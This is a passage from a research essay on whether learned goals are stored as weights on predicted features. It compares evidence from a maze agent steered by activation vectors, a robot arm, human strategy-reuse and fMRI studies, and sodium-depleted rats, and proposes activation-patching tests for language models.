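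A similar vector for the top right corner had the opposite asymmetry. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, as expected if the network adds up separate influences. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The evidence supports several partly separate goals that depend on context and are spread over redundant channels, but it doesn't show that they are stored as a compact list of weights.

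### A robot that learns which states lead to which

In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether predictive structure helps a robot arm combine skills. The robot learned by imitating more than 50,000 demonstrations, and took its goal from a written instruction or a picture of the desired result. They added a second training objective that makes the network's code for a state more similar to its codes for later states in the same demonstration, and less similar to its codes for unrelated states. They sampled the delay between paired states so that later states counted for less, as in the successor representation.

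Suppose one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, but none goes from A to C. If the codes for B and C are similar because C follows B, then asking the robot to reach C from A resembles asking it to reach B, which it has already learned to do.

The tests combined familiar steps in ways that no recording did:

| Written instructions | With temporal alignment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
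| Several similar steps in a row | 88.9% | 30% |
| Handling several objects of one type | 83.3% | 43.3% |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones | 60% | 33.3% |

The method did not differ significantly from the others on single steps. The same system without temporal alignment failed every attempt in the second row, so the added objective seems to account for much of the gain. Results in simulation were more mixed. The method did best in three of the five environments that require joining recordings together, but in another environment, where a simulated arm moves a cube, it succeeded 9.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the best reinforcement learning method.

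The codes resemble a successor representation but aren't quite one. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, point out that each training pair comes from a single recording. The robot needs a policy that crosses from one recording to another, so the objective doesn't directly estimate that policy's visits. They propose a different objective and prove that it approximates the successor representation in finite environments.

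The robot is only partly relevant to whether learned goals are stored as weights on features. Its network has learned something about which events follow which, and this helps it pursue new combinations. But its goal comes from outside with each instruction, and the system doesn't multiply predicted features by weights.

### People who reuse old strategies

Psychologists have looked for the same decomposition in people. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) gave participants a two-step decision task with several features and a reward function that kept changing. They ran three exploratory experiments and a large confirmatory one with a preregistered analysis. Participants who learned the task applied policies they already knew to new situations, as an agent using GPI would.

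Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, then looked for the components of GPI in the brain. They scanned 38 participants playing a game. On each trial, participants saw the prices of three kinds of gem, some of them negative, and chose one of four cities to collect gems from. Each city's gem counts stayed fixed during a block of trials. The prices were w, the gem counts were φ, and the profit was φ·w.

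Two of the cities were always best under the training prices, but the test prices made the other two slightly better. Under prices of −1, 1 and 1, for example, the best city was worth 180, and the two that had been best in training were worth 160 and 40. Someone who knew every city's gems would choose the city worth 180. An agent that used GPI with only the two policies that had succeeded in training would choose the one worth 160. Someone acting from habit would go to either of the two cities that were best in training, whatever the prices.

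Participants went to one of the old cities on 68.8% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 92.9% of the time. The second figure is hard to explain as habit, because the participants had never seen these prices and got no feedback on their choices.

The scans supported part of this account, giving neural evidence for stored policies but none for the features that should go with them. The researchers could detect the better of the old cities in activity from a visual region slightly more often than chance, 28.1% against 25%. The figure for a part of the prefrontal cortex was 25.9%. Participants with a stronger signal in the visual region also reused that city more. But the researchers could not detect the gem counts in any region they examined. Their decoder had been trained on numbers in a different task, which may have made it less sensitive,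 and participants may have worked out a choice once and then repeated it.

Several other explanations remain possible. Each choice ended the trial, so there were no later steps to predict, and ψ was the same as φ. Participants planning with a partial model, who remembered the two good cities well and the others badly, would therefore make the same choices as GPI. The participants who remembered the bad cities' gems least accurately did reuse old choices more. For one set of test prices, choices were evenly split between the old and new cities, which fits a universal value function that generalises from similar prices. The best city was also only 10 to 20 points ahead of the better old one, so participants had little reason to work out the value of all four options.

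Other studies suggest a mixture. Ludwig (2025) found that people combined transferable features with values specific to each task in an experiment where animals with different tastes wanted fruit from the same places. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) report in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* that people sometimes persist with the goal of avoiding punishment after the reward changes.

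### Rats that suddenly want salt

Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they drink it eagerly when depleted of sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching change in midbrain dopamine neurons. When the animals tasted salt, the neurons' activity fell below its resting level in normal rats but rose in depleted rats, even higher than it had for sugar.

Experiments on signals that rats have learned to associate with salt are more revealing than this result, which could be a simple change in taste. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had drunk a sour or bitter flavour mixed with salt. After their first sodium depletion, they sought out and drank the flavoured liquid without salt, although they had never tasted salt while depleted. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that rats perform actions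 associated with salt more when their sodium is depleted than when it is balanced, even the first time.

A stored value for the flavour can't explain this, because the rat learned that value entirely while salt was unpleasant. If the rat instead stores the prediction that the flavour means salt, and its body supplies the weight on salt, the flavour becomes attractive as soon as the weight changes sign. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts with the animal's current internal state.

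The rats come closer to meeting the criteria than any of the trained networks above, at least in their behaviour. Only the weight on salt appears to change, while the rat keeps what it has learned and acts correctly without relearning. However, planning with a model would produce the same behaviour. The rat could recall that the flavour leads to salt and evaluate salt according to its current need. Because the flavour and the salt are only one step apart, ψ and a one-step model make the same prediction. The weight on salt is also innate, as we would expect in an animal that regulates sodium, so the result is little evidence about whether learning creates adjustable weights for goals that an animal or a network acquires from reward.

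Rats don't always change a learned action when its reward loses value, either. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats had long preferred a lever that delivered saccharin, a sweetener, to one that delivered cocaine. The researchers then made some of them ill after drinking saccharin, and their intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. Despite this learned dislike, when these rats were given the levers again with neither reward available, they still pressed the saccharin lever more, as did the rats that hadn't been made ill. Rats can therefore show both patterns, and the salt results shouldn't be generalised to every goal an animal has.

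### Telling the alternatives apart

An agent can respond to changing rewards without storing weights on features. It might keep separate policies and switch between them, have habits triggered by particular surroundings, or work out its goal afresh from the prompt each time. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) note in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that an agent with several objectives could use several parallel models or a single conditional one, and that how separate the parts stay depends partly on the network's capacity. A small network trained on many rewards can't hold a separate policy for each.

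| How the agent works | New mixture of familiar rewards | Reward changes, surroundings don't | Surroundings change, reward doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on predicted features | Can choose an action that no earlier reward favoured | Behaviour changes once the weights do | Same goal |
| Separate policies and a switch | Repeats one of the old behaviours | Behaviour changes if the switch detects it | Goal changes if the switch is misled |
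| Context-dependent habits | Repeats whatever the surroundings trigger | Old behaviour continues | Behaviour may change |

The first column is the easiest to test. Suppose an agent has policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starts at J with weights (1, 1). If it can only switch between the two policies, it goes down or up. If it multiplies ψ by w, it takes "middle", which is worth 1.4. The test has to start at J because at S an agent using GPI over these two policies goes left, as one of the old policies would. An agent that switches between policies would also pass if it had a third policy for mixtures, so the experimenter needs to test enough new weightings that a separate policy for each becomes implausible.

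None of this distinguishes stored ψ from planning with a model. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the dynamics, as Russek and colleagues did by blocking a familiar route. The experimenter can then check whether an agent that has learned of the block reroutes while still far from it, as a planner would.

A language model might infer its goal from the prompt instead of storing it in its parameters. It could represent something like the reward weights w in its activations and multiply them by predicted features from then on. To check, researchers could copy the relevant activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another. If those activations hold the goal, the model should pursue the first prompt's goal using the facts in the second. If the model rereads the prompt at every step, the effect should fade unless the researchers repeat the edit. If they also removed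 every clue about what is wanted, any goal the model still pursued consistently would have to come from its parameters.

Brown and Young's agents would be good ones to test first, because the fitted weights predict the result for every pair of objects. If researchers found activity that encodes the weight on red and reduced that activity, the agent's preferences should shift away from the red object in the 108 pairs with exactly one red object. Its choices in the other 168 pairs should not change, and it should still be able to reach a red object when that is the only object in the maze.
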